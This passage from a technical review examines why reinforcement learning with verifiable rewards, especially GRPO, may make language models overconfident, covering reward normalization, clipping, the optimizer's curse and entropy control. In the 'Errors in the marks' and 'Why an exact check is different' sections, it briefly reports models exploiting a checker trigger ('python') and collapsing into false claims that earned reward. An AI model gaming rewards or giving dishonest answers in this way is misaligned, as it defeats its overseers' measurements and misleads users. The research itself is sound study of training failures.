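With three outcomes, the distortion can change which one looks most likely. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model's forecasts are all close to one third each, and differ mainly in how much probability they shift to the first outcome, taken equally from the other two. Under the Brier score, the spread of scores when the first outcome occurs is then twice the spread when either of the others does. Halving the first outcome's weight and rescaling gives a target of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which makes the second outcome look most likely.

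Ye and colleagues found overconfidence in practice. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market. They used two rewards, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and trained with and without the division for each. Their Brier score adds up the errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771.

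| Reward | Brier score with the division | Without it | Invalid forecasts with the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Invalid forecasts receive the worst possible score, and they account for about half of the gap in the first row but none in the second. The share of questions on which the outcome the model rated most likely was correct did not differ significantly. The division made the forecasts too sharp, which mostly harmed calibration rather than the model's ability to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

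### Leaving the division out

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already dropped the division for similar reasons. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model's response described this as almost impossible and gave a probability of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

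This comparison is weaker evidence than an ECE. Many questions on a prediction market have a nearly certain answer, so a good forecaster should often be above 90% or below 10%, and 7.9% could even be too few. Better evidence comes from a longer run without the division, on about 100,000 questions. It lowered the model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.054 and its Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192. (The market's own prices scored 0.043 and 0.151.)

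Dropping the division made some of the model's explanations in that run switch between English and Chinese or break off into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text before the longer run, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

*GDPO* (2026) reports a more serious failure in a task with two rewards, one for calling software tools correctly and one for using the required format. A small Qwen model trained with GRPO used the correct format in 76% of its responses. Without the division, that figure was 0%, averaged over five runs, although accuracy was almost the same. But *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that dropping the division improved how faithfully Llama-3.1-8B expresses uncertainty, by an average of 0.06 on the paper's measure. Dropping the division therefore seems worthwhile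 when the reward scores a probability, but developers may need other safeguards to keep training stable.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards are different

Bereket and Leskovec's explanation depends on the group's standard deviation varying with the outcome of a chance event. A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, so the standard deviation varies only with the number of right responses in the group.

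Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what the division does in this case. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, the expected update is then

(gradient of p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Without the division, the expected update would be the gradient of p, so the division multiplies the whole update for a question by a single number. This makes some questions count more than others, but it can't favour a confident response over a hesitant one to the same question. GRPO then maximizes the arcsine of √p instead of p. Both are highest when p = 1, so the two versions have the same optimum.

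Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups, which the last column applies to groups of eight.

| Success rate p | Weight with very large groups | Weight with groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

The weights are symmetric, so a question with a success rate of 0.05 gets the same weight as one with a success rate of 0.95. In large groups, a question the model almost always gets right counts more than twice as much as one it gets right half the time. In groups of eight, the first question counts only about 1.3 times as much, because most of its groups contain no wrong response and contribute nothing.

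This reweighting could still raise confidence indirectly. Extra training on nearly solved questions makes the model more deterministic on them, and that determinism may carry over to questions it gets wrong. But the division would only strengthen this effect, since training without it also pushes p towards 1.

The available experiments suggest that the division matters little when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved the quality and variety of responses when the rewards were noisy scores from a reward model, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems. Accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that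 dropped both the division and the length normalization. Neither result is about calibration, so the division could still affect confidence.

### Is the group average biased too?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the other half of GRPO's formula, the subtraction of the group's average reward. It starts from the fact that a group produces an update only if it contains at least one right and one wrong response.

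If a question has a 10% success rate and responses are sampled in groups of eight, right responses make up about 18% of the average mixed group, because groups with no right response drop out. Before dividing by the standard deviation, a right response in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.79, whereas the true success rate would give it 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Likewise, a wrong answer to a question with a 90% success rate gets −0.79 instead of −0.90. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives too little credit for right answers to hard questions and too small a penalty for wrong answers to easy ones. They also prove that the division doesn't remove the bias.

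The bias toward penalizing errors on easy questions too little, which could plausibly cause overconfidence, exists only if one leaves out the groups that produce no update, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. When those groups count as zeros, the expected update without the division is the true gradient times 7/8 for every question, easy or hard. This is the factor (G − 1)/G from Bereket and Leskovec's analysis, and a slightly higher learning rate would cancel it.

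Yang and colleagues' remedy adjusts the advantages according to each question's difficulty, and it raised accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The gain doesn't show that the bias had caused a problem, because giving hard questions more weight could help for other reasons.

### Clipping

Clipping is another possible source of bias. It caps the relative change in a token's probability, so more probable tokens can gain more in absolute terms. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.6 can gain about 0.12 before its updates stop, but one with probability 0.01 can gain only about 0.002. A token above 0.83 never reaches the upper limit, because a 20% increase would push its probability past 1.

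Random rewards can isolate this effect. If a coin flip decides each reward, the rewards contain no information, so any consistent change in the policy must come from the algorithm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with groups of 16 and a clipping limit of 0.2. Policy entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The covariance formula of Cui and colleagues predicts no change in either case, because random advantages are unrelated to the model's probabilities, but the formula leaves out clipping and second-order effects.

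Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that, without clipping, random updates raise entropy when the policy is lopsided, because they push it towards balance. If the policy is already balanced, they push it towards an extreme and entropy falls. For a choice between two options, entropy rises on average if the likelier option has a probability above about 82%, and falls otherwise. Chen and colleagues measured how skewed the Qwen model's policy was to check that it was in the range where entropy rises.

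Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models. They attributed the improvement to clipping, because it lets already likely responses gain the most probability. But in later experiments by Chen and colleagues, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Chen and colleagues estimate that the clipping correction was at most about one seventeenth the size of the rest of the update, too small to teach the model anything useful. So clipping can narrow a policy without making it more accurate, as a theory of overconfidence requires.

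Removing clipping altogether is risky. When Chen and colleagues trained a distilled Llama model without it, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but the gradients exploded around step 150 and accuracy dropped sharply.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the upper and lower limits have opposite effects on entropy. The upper limit cuts off increases in token probability, including increases for unlikely tokens that would have spread the distribution out. The lower limit cuts off decreases, which keeps unlikely tokens from disappearing. These effects depend on the fact that trained language models put most of the probability at each position on a few tokens, and the paper proves that they aren't universal. Developers can therefore adjust entropy by changing the limits, for instance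 by raising the upper one to increase it.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, blame clipping for overconfidence under ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics problems for 240 steps, and token confidence approached 1 in both correct and incorrect responses. They argue that the probabilities of rewarded tokens keep rising until they reach the upper clipping limit, while those of penalized tokens stop falling at the lower one. As described, the two limits work the same way, so this explanation doesn't show why confidence rises overall. It also conflicts with Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which entropy collapsed almost as fast with a single update per batch, when clipping has no effect.

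Bereket and Leskovec found no harm from clipping. In their synthetic test, they made ten updates per batch with clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.001, the second so tight that it clips very often. Without the division by the standard deviation, ECE was 0.005 with either limit, compared with 0.002 for a single update without clipping. With the division, it was 0.239 every time. All their CRISPR runs also used clipping, and only the one with the division became overconfident.

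These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who measured policy entropy rather than calibration. A model that always writes "70%" has zero entropy at that token but may be perfectly calibrated. In Bereket and Leskovec's task, the reward determines which number the policy should settle on, so clipping can speed up entropy loss without changing the forecast. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't constrain stated confidence in this way, so Bereket and Leskovec's result doesn't rule out that clipping raises stated confidence in ordinary RLVR.

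## The view that training selects on noise, as in the optimizer's curse

Training could produce overconfidence even if the reward and the advantage formula were both sound, because it strengthens some responses that scored well only by luck. Decision theorists have studied the same problem in people who pick the option with the highest estimated value.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

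EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes the standard example, from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options all have a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each value with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option is on average 0.85 worse than estimated. With thirty options, the average gap grows to about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

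The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the disappointment for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
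| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A simulation error produced the 0.22 first reported for a gap of 1. The correct value is 0.54, so the optimizer's curse fades more slowly than originally thought.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how the true values of such options are usually distributed. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the revised estimate is

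prior mean + α × (estimate − prior mean), with α = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²].

In the three-option example, the true values have no spread, so α is 0 and every estimate shrinks to 0, the correct value. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, α is one half. The highest of three raw estimates then averages 1.20, but the option with that estimate is worth 0.60 on average, which matches the average revised estimate.

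The correction can also change which option wins. Suppose the prior has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5. An estimate of 60 with an error spread of 10 shrinks to 48, while an estimate of 50 with an error spread of 1 shrinks only to 49.8, so it wins. The correction depends on a realistic prior, which is often hard to get.

Shrinkage calibrates the estimates, so that among all the options with a given estimate, the average true value equals that estimate. The raw estimates in the example are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of the same option average out to its true value, but they are not calibrated.

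### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model picks at random among four options, one of which is right. A group of eight responses has a 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, chance of containing at least one right answer. If exactly one response is right and it begins "I'm certain it's", the update reinforces the expressed certainty along with the answer. A Bayesian would discount the success because it may have been luck, but GRPO does not.

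This account is weak because it leaves out the wrong responses. If all eight responses in a group begin "I'm certain it's" and only one is right, the phrase gets no net push even within that group. The advantages sum to zero, so the wrong responses together push the phrase down exactly as hard as the right one pushes it up.

Lucky guesses can affect how confidently a model words its answers only if its responses differ in confidence. Suppose four of eight responses open with certainty and four with doubt, and two of the eight guesses are correct. Both correct guesses fall among the certain responses in about 21% of such groups, among the doubtful ones in another 21%, and one in each in the remaining 57%. Luck is therefore as likely to reinforce doubt as certainty, so random guessing makes training noisier without favouring confidence.

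The same argument applies to responses that reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) derives the average advantage of these flawed responses in large groups. Suppose half of a model's responses use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and are right 25% of the time. A flawed response gets an advantage of about +0.86 when its answer is right and −1.16 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.66. Training should therefore make flawed reasoning rarer if it succeeds less often than sound reasoning.

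In practice, flawed reasoning seems to persist. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check the reasoning in correct responses from three other models, and it found errors in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its correct responses still contained flawed reasoning throughout training. When they gave these flawed responses the same negative reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024.

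Luck is a poor explanation for that constant 30%, since training should make unreliable methods less common. The flawed responses that remain probably use shortcuts that regularly work on the training problems, such as skipping a step that happens not to matter. Some may not be seriously flawed, since Ding and colleagues found that many models they tried as checkers flagged trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction.

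An experiment with multiple-choice questions separates luck from shortcuts more cleanly. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) reduced questions to two options, the right answer and one wrong one. One version kept the wrong option the model had chosen least often when it erred, and the other kept the one it had chosen most often. A random guess succeeds half the time in both. On a ten-option test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% after training with the least-chosen wrong options and 53.2% after training with the most-chosen ones. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% and 47.0%. The difference must come from how easily a model can rule out the wrong option without working out the right one.

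Guo and colleagues also varied the number of options from two to ten. Accuracy was highest when training and test questions had the same number of options. Training on questions with more options than the test questions had reduced accuracy, even though it made lucky guesses less likely. They did not measure confidence in either experiment.

### Why an exact check is different

In the optimizer's curse, the analyst sees an estimate and later learns the true value. An exact check gives the true value immediately. If the right answer is 10, a response that ends in "10" earns a reward of 1 and would earn 1 on every later check, so the reward doesn't overstate the value of that response on that question.

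A sample can give a wrong estimate of the value of a habit, such as guessing with confidence. A habit that succeeds a quarter of the time may succeed in five of eight samples, or in none, but over many groups these errors cancel. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) prove a version of this in *Honesty Is a Race*, for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. They show that when a model chooses between two verdicts on a question, the expected push depends only on the difference between their average rewards.

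Researchers tested how much luck matters by rewarding a model partly at random. The model had to say whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Answering yes always earned a reward, even when the answer was false. For statements that don't follow, the honest answer required a supporting list. In one set of runs, that answer earned a reward only if a program accepted the list. In the other set, a lottery decided the reward, with odds equal to the model's initial success rate.

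At the start of training, honest verdicts earned 5% less reward on average than the false claim under both schemes. All four lottery runs collapsed into making the false claim, because this small difference in average reward outweighed the randomness of individual rewards. Honesty also declined at first in the four runs with the checking program, but it recovered to between 68% and 85% of verdicts as the model's lists improved. The experiment measured the model's verdicts, not its stated confidence.

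Luck can cause lasting overconfidence only if something keeps it from averaging out. Training may use too few samples, the grades may be wrong, or the training questions may differ from those users ask.

### Random drift between two correct responses

A policy can drift during a finite training run even when every response is graded correctly. Suppose a policy gives two correct responses, A and B, a probability of 45% each and a wrong response 10%, and each response has its own logit. In 43% of groups of eight samples, all eight are correct, so GRPO makes no update, even if the group contains seven As and one B.

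Drift occurs only if the group contains at least one wrong response. If a group has five As and two Bs, all correct, and one wrong response, each correct response gets an advantage of √(1/7) ≈ 0.378. The push on A's logit is then 5 × 0.378 ≈ 1.89, and on B's it is 2 × 0.378 ≈ 0.76. A's logit rises more than B's only because A was sampled more often.

More generally, take a group with k right responses, where k is at least 1. Each right response has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k). Since A and B are equally likely, the number of As minus the number of Bs averages zero and has a standard deviation of √k. With a step size of η, the change in the log-odds of A against B therefore has a standard deviation of

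(η/8) × √((8 − k)/k) × √k = (η/8) × √(number of wrong responses).

These random steps add up slowly. With one wrong response per group and a step size of 0.1, the standard deviation of the log-odds after 100 updates is 0.125, which corresponds to a split of about 53% to 47%. The calculation ignores the tendency of the more probable response to gain further probability, which Lochab and colleagues observed in their toy policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same tendency in a model of GRPO's average behaviour, where the correct response with the highest initial probability eventually dominates. Drift stops once the model stops making mistakes on the question.

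Random drift could in principle remove expressions of doubt, but it doesn't favor removing them. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "10" or "10, though I'm not certain", and both earn the same reward. Drift will then remove the plain answer as often as the hedged one. If one version does become more likely, its lead won't grow on average when the hedge comes after the answer, because the expected update to the hedge's words is zero.

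If drift were the only cause, confidence would fall in about as many training runs as it rises. Average stated confidence rose in both runs by Damani and colleagues and in the one by Ma and colleagues, judging by their calibration scores. Chance alone would produce three rises in three runs one time in eight, so this is weak evidence against drift. The random-reward experiment by Chen and colleagues is stronger evidence, at least for entropy, because random rewards without clipping made the policy less concentrated.

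### Errors in the marks

A checker that makes mistakes brings back the gap between measured and true value. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. Rad and colleagues show that such random errors slow learning without changing its direction, as long as right answers still earn more than wrong ones. If the two earn the same, the model drifts without learning anything systematic.

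Experiments mostly show that training can tolerate noisy rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. In one of those studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. But models differ in how much noise they can tolerate, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

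Errors that a policy can learn to trigger do far more damage. In another study from the review, a checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), once the trigger earns reward, genuine attempts at the task score below the group's average, so training suppresses them. When a trigger in the same study worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

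This suggests that faulty marks would raise confidence when the errors favor confident answers. A checker that accepts wrong answers at random would not favor them, but a judge model that marks answers correct because they sound confident would reward that tone every time, much like the reward models tested by Leng and colleagues. The cause would then be a biased reward rather than the optimizer's curse.

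Noise can also come from the world, as when an event forecast at 70% doesn't happen. Bereket and Leskovec ran the closest available test of whether such noise inflates stated probabilities, and their models stayed well calibrated without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. But their reward scored the stated probability, so it corrected forecasts that luck had pushed too high, which an ordinary outcome reward doesn't do.

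### Training questions and chosen checkpoints

Exact marks can still mislead if the questions are a limited sample. Training searches for a policy that scores well on a fixed set of questions, and some of that policy's success won't carry over to other questions. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes the general problem. Even if a method estimates the value of any single policy without bias, its estimate for the policy that scored best is too high. Testing the chosen policy on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate.

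Evaluating a policy on fresh data protects less against the optimizer's curse when the policy changes the situations it faces and a model has to predict the outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) simulates the placement of refugees in cities, with employment set up so that no policy could raise it above the level under random placement. A standard evaluation method still reported gains of about 60%. The paper also proves that large false gains are possible even when the predictive model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and when the policy is chosen and evaluated on separate samples. Errors that are small on past placements can become large on the placements that the new policy favours.

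Outcome training has a comparable gap between training and use. If a model gets 95% of its training questions right and 70% of new ones, and states 95% confidence on every question, it would be 25 points overconfident on the new ones. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model loosely fits this pattern. But the optimizer's curse doesn't explain why the model's confidence rose, because the reward didn't tie stated confidence to success in training.

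Developers introduce another round of selection when they save several versions of a model during training and release the one with the best benchmark score. Suppose ten such checkpoints would all get 60% of questions right in the long run, and a developer tests each on 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the best checkpoint would look about 5 points better than it is if the scores varied independently. Checkpoints from one run share many mistakes, so the real figure is smaller.

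Selecting on noise hides overconfidence more than it creates it. If the chosen checkpoint always states 90% confidence but its true accuracy is 60%, its calibration error is 30 points. Selection inflates its measured accuracy to 65%, so the error appears to be only 25 points.

### An experiment on self-improvement loops

The best measurements of the optimizer's curse in language models come from systems that rewrite their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models with fixed weights propose four rewrites of an instruction, score each on a small set of questions, and keep the best one if it beat the current instruction.

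Let s be the spread of the rewrites' true effects and e the spread of the errors specific to each rewrite. On a fresh set of questions, the measured gain of the best-scoring rewrite exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ = √(s² + e²) and h² = s²/σ².

κ is the expected maximum of several standard normal draws, which is 0.85 for three draws and 1.03 for four. The factor h² plays the same role as α in Smith and Winkler's correction. If all the rewrites are equally good, s is 0 and the formula gives 0.85e for three of them, as in the original example. If s is 2 points and e is 6 points, the highest-scoring of four rewrites looks 5.9 points better than it is, and its true advantage over the average rewrite is about 0.7 points.

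Accepting only apparent improvements is more misleading when most changes are harmful. Hu and Tang give the example of a single rewrite that lowers performance by e, where the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The rewrite is accepted only if the noise exceeds e, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53e, so the log shows an average gain of 0.53e for a change that caused a loss of e.

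In the experiments, a first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did. A pre-registered study of up to 20 rounds followed, with results checked on 600 separate questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 points when 16 questions were used for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 were used. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the formula's average prediction was close (9.0 points against an observed 9.1 with 16 questions), but it missed by several points in individual settings.

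GEPA, a widely used tool for improving prompts, also overstated its gains. With 16 validation questions, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task where the real gain was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2.

Hu and Tang tried an acceptance rule that corrected the estimates with Bayesian shrinkage, using a prior from earlier runs. Its instructions ended 2.1 points below those from the simple keep-if-better rule, a difference that could be chance. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions was more useful, because it removed the bias from the reported gain and cut the gain's typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

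These figures shouldn't be applied to RLVR. A loop that keeps only the best scorer compares every later rewrite with that winner's inflated score. A gradient step changes probabilities only slightly, and fresh samples in the next batch can reverse a change that came from luck. Also, Hu and Tang measured score inflation, not a model's confidence in its answers.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to isolate the effect of lucky selection on stated confidence under outcome training. Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues compared confidence before and after training, but their runs mixed answers that were correct by luck with answers that were correct through ability. Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect by using random rewards, but they measured entropy and accuracy rather than stated confidence.

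A direct test could add unanswerable four-option questions to an ordinary training set and mark each response to them right with a 25% chance. Over many runs, it would compare the model's stated confidence with that of a model trained without those questions. If confidence were higher on average with the added questions, luck would be raising it. If confidence only varied more from run to run, luck would be adding drift, and the consistent rise seen so far would need another cause.

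## Whether keeping output entropy high keeps confidence honest

Even if policy entropy falls as a model becomes overconfident, keeping entropy up may do nothing for the model's stated confidence. A model that varies its wording, its method and even its answer can still end every response with "I'm certain". Calibration doesn't require high entropy either, since a deterministic model that always adds "60%" is perfectly calibrated if it gets 60% of its questions right.

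Token confidence is more closely tied to entropy because both come from the same probabilities. Even so, more entropy isn't necessarily the right amount. An entropy bonus adds αH to the training objective, where H is the policy entropy and α is a coefficient. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and on questions of this kind the first is right with probability p. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus bonus gives the first answer a probability of

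1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/α)).

With an entropy coefficient of α = 0.4, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets a probability of 62%, and one with a 90% chance gets 88%, which is close to calibrated. But researchers use coefficients of around 0.001 to 0.01. With α = 0.005, both answers get a probability of almost 100%. A bonus of the usual size can therefore slow the approach to certainty on a decision like this one, but it doesn't prevent it.

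### Entropy bonuses, fixed and adaptive

Cui and colleagues tried four fixed coefficients. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with their other baselines.

An entropy regularization coefficient that works in one set-up doesn't carry over to others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005, and entropy had exploded by step 40. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used the same model and found that 0.001 eased entropy collapse, while 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training.

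An entropy bonus too weak to keep two answers in balance can still wreck the whole policy, because the easiest way to raise entropy is to spread probability over the whole vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues looked at the first token of a model whose entropy had exploded and found the probability spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, most of it on meaningless tokens. If a model is certain of its next token, moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative adds 0.056 to the entropy, while spreading that 1% over 100,000 tokens adds 0.171, about three times as much. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that 1% means about ten stray tokens, and each makes the text after it less predictable.

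Their remedy, SIREN, counts entropy only over the most likely tokens at each position, and only at the positions where entropy is highest. It also penalises departures from the initial entropy level instead of rewarding every increase. On five maths benchmarks, SIREN's average accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for a plain entropy bonus and 44.2% for no bonus. The gain was larger when the researchers took the most common answer among several samples (54.6%, against 49.2% and 48.7%). More scattered wrong answers could explain the larger gain, and would also make low agreement among samples a better warning of error, but the researchers didn't test this.

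An adaptive bonus works more like a thermostat. The Skywork team, which developed the rule for its OR1 models, sets a target entropy δ and applies the bonus only when entropy is below it. At step k,

αₖ = cₖ if Hₖ < δ, and 0 otherwise;

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + β if Hₖ < δ, and cₖ − β otherwise,

where β is a small fixed step. The longer entropy stays too low, the stronger the bonus gets.

Jin and colleagues set the target entropy δ to 0.3657, the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and stayed near the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and ended higher than in the run without a bonus. This result counts against the idea, suggested by Cui and colleagues' curve, that a policy has to give up entropy to gain accuracy.

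### Clipping limits and high-covariance tokens

Raising the upper clipping limit, usually from 0.2 to 0.28, lets the probability of an unlikely token rise more in each batch. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and hits the limit in ten consecutive batches reaches 0.062 with a limit of 0.2 and 0.118 with a limit of 0.28.

This remedy can raise entropy too far. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the raised limit and saw entropy spike between steps 10 and 80. It stayed high and volatile after step 100, while accuracy levelled off. The words the model produced at high-entropy positions included "wait" and "perhaps" early in training, but by step 80 "so" and "let" dominated. In this case high entropy did not preserve the language of doubt, although the observation concerns single words rather than confidence ratings.

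Cui and colleagues proposed two more selective methods, based on their covariance formula. For each token in a batch they calculate

(log-probability − batch average) × (advantage − batch average).

The product is large and positive for likely tokens with high advantages and unlikely tokens with low advantages, and updates on these tokens lower entropy. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%, so a few tokens account for much of the effect. Clip-Cov randomly picks 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with high products and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov still updates on the tokens with the highest products but adds a penalty on those tokens for moving away from the policy that generated the batch.

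| Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Raised upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Other groups have had less success with these methods. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, Clip-Cov scored 43.0% and KL-Cov 44.5%, against 44.2% without either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two model sizes, with one run each. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies on the 3-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses reached the length limit without giving a boxed answer.

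### Quantile baselines

Wu, Huang and colleagues try to prevent both entropy collapse and entropy explosion by having GRPO subtract a quantile of the group's rewards, instead of their average, from each reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, the quantile is 0 if the group's success rate is at most 1 − K and 1 if the rate is higher, where K is a setting they usually put at 0.4.

In a group with 2 right responses out of 8, the baseline is then 0, so the right responses get an advantage of 1/0.433 ≈ +2.31 and the wrong ones get zero. With 6 right out of 8, the baseline is 1, so the right responses get zero and the wrong ones get −2.31. So training reinforces rare successes on hard questions and penalizes the remaining failures on easy ones. About 80% of responses get an advantage of zero.

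The paper offers a proof that, among all baselines between 0 and 1, this choice gives the smallest one-step rise in entropy on hard questions and the smallest fall on easy ones. The proof has a gap. It uses a formula for the change in each logit that holds only when advantages average zero, and these advantages don't. With very large groups and one update per batch, the right responses alone contribute

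(1/σ) × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = (gradient of p)/σ,

where the sum runs over right responses, p is the success rate and σ = √(p(1 − p)). Penalizing only the wrong responses gives −(gradient of 1 − p)/σ, which is the same thing. Both equal GRPO's own expected update, as Davis and Recht derived it. The quantile can therefore affect entropy only through finite groups, reused samples and clipping.

It seems to stabilize training in practice. When it was added to the raised clipping limit on Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 39.7% to 48.2% and the entropy spike was suppressed. The share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed (71.2% to 71.6%). The ablations also fit the view that clipping is involved. Most of the benefit came from ignoring wrong responses to hard questions when the upper limit was 0.28, but ignoring right responses to easy ones mattered more when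 it was 0.2.

### Raising entropy first and lowering it later

One of the stronger methods from 2026 lowers entropy late in training. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the clipping limits depend on a token's probability and on the stage of training. In its best-performing schedule, the upper limit for unlikely tokens starts out generous, which raises entropy, and tightens to 0.2 by the halfway point. In the second half, the lower limit loosens for unlikely tokens, so penalties can push their probabilities further down and entropy falls.

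Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 33.1% on AIME 2024 with this schedule, compared with 24.4% for GRPO and 30.5% for the raised upper limit. On programming problems it scored 24.8%, against 15.8% for GRPO. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved much less on AIME 2024, from 15.9% to 17.0%, and did slightly worse on AIME 2025.

The schedule uses entropy for exploration during training. Its designers want the finished model to be consistent, and they report accuracy and success over repeated attempts, not calibration. Most work on entropy has the same aim. Hao and colleagues, for instance, tested their token-reweighting method on six maths and three coding benchmarks. A method can score very well on such measures and still produce an overconfident model.

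### What moved entropy in one set of runs

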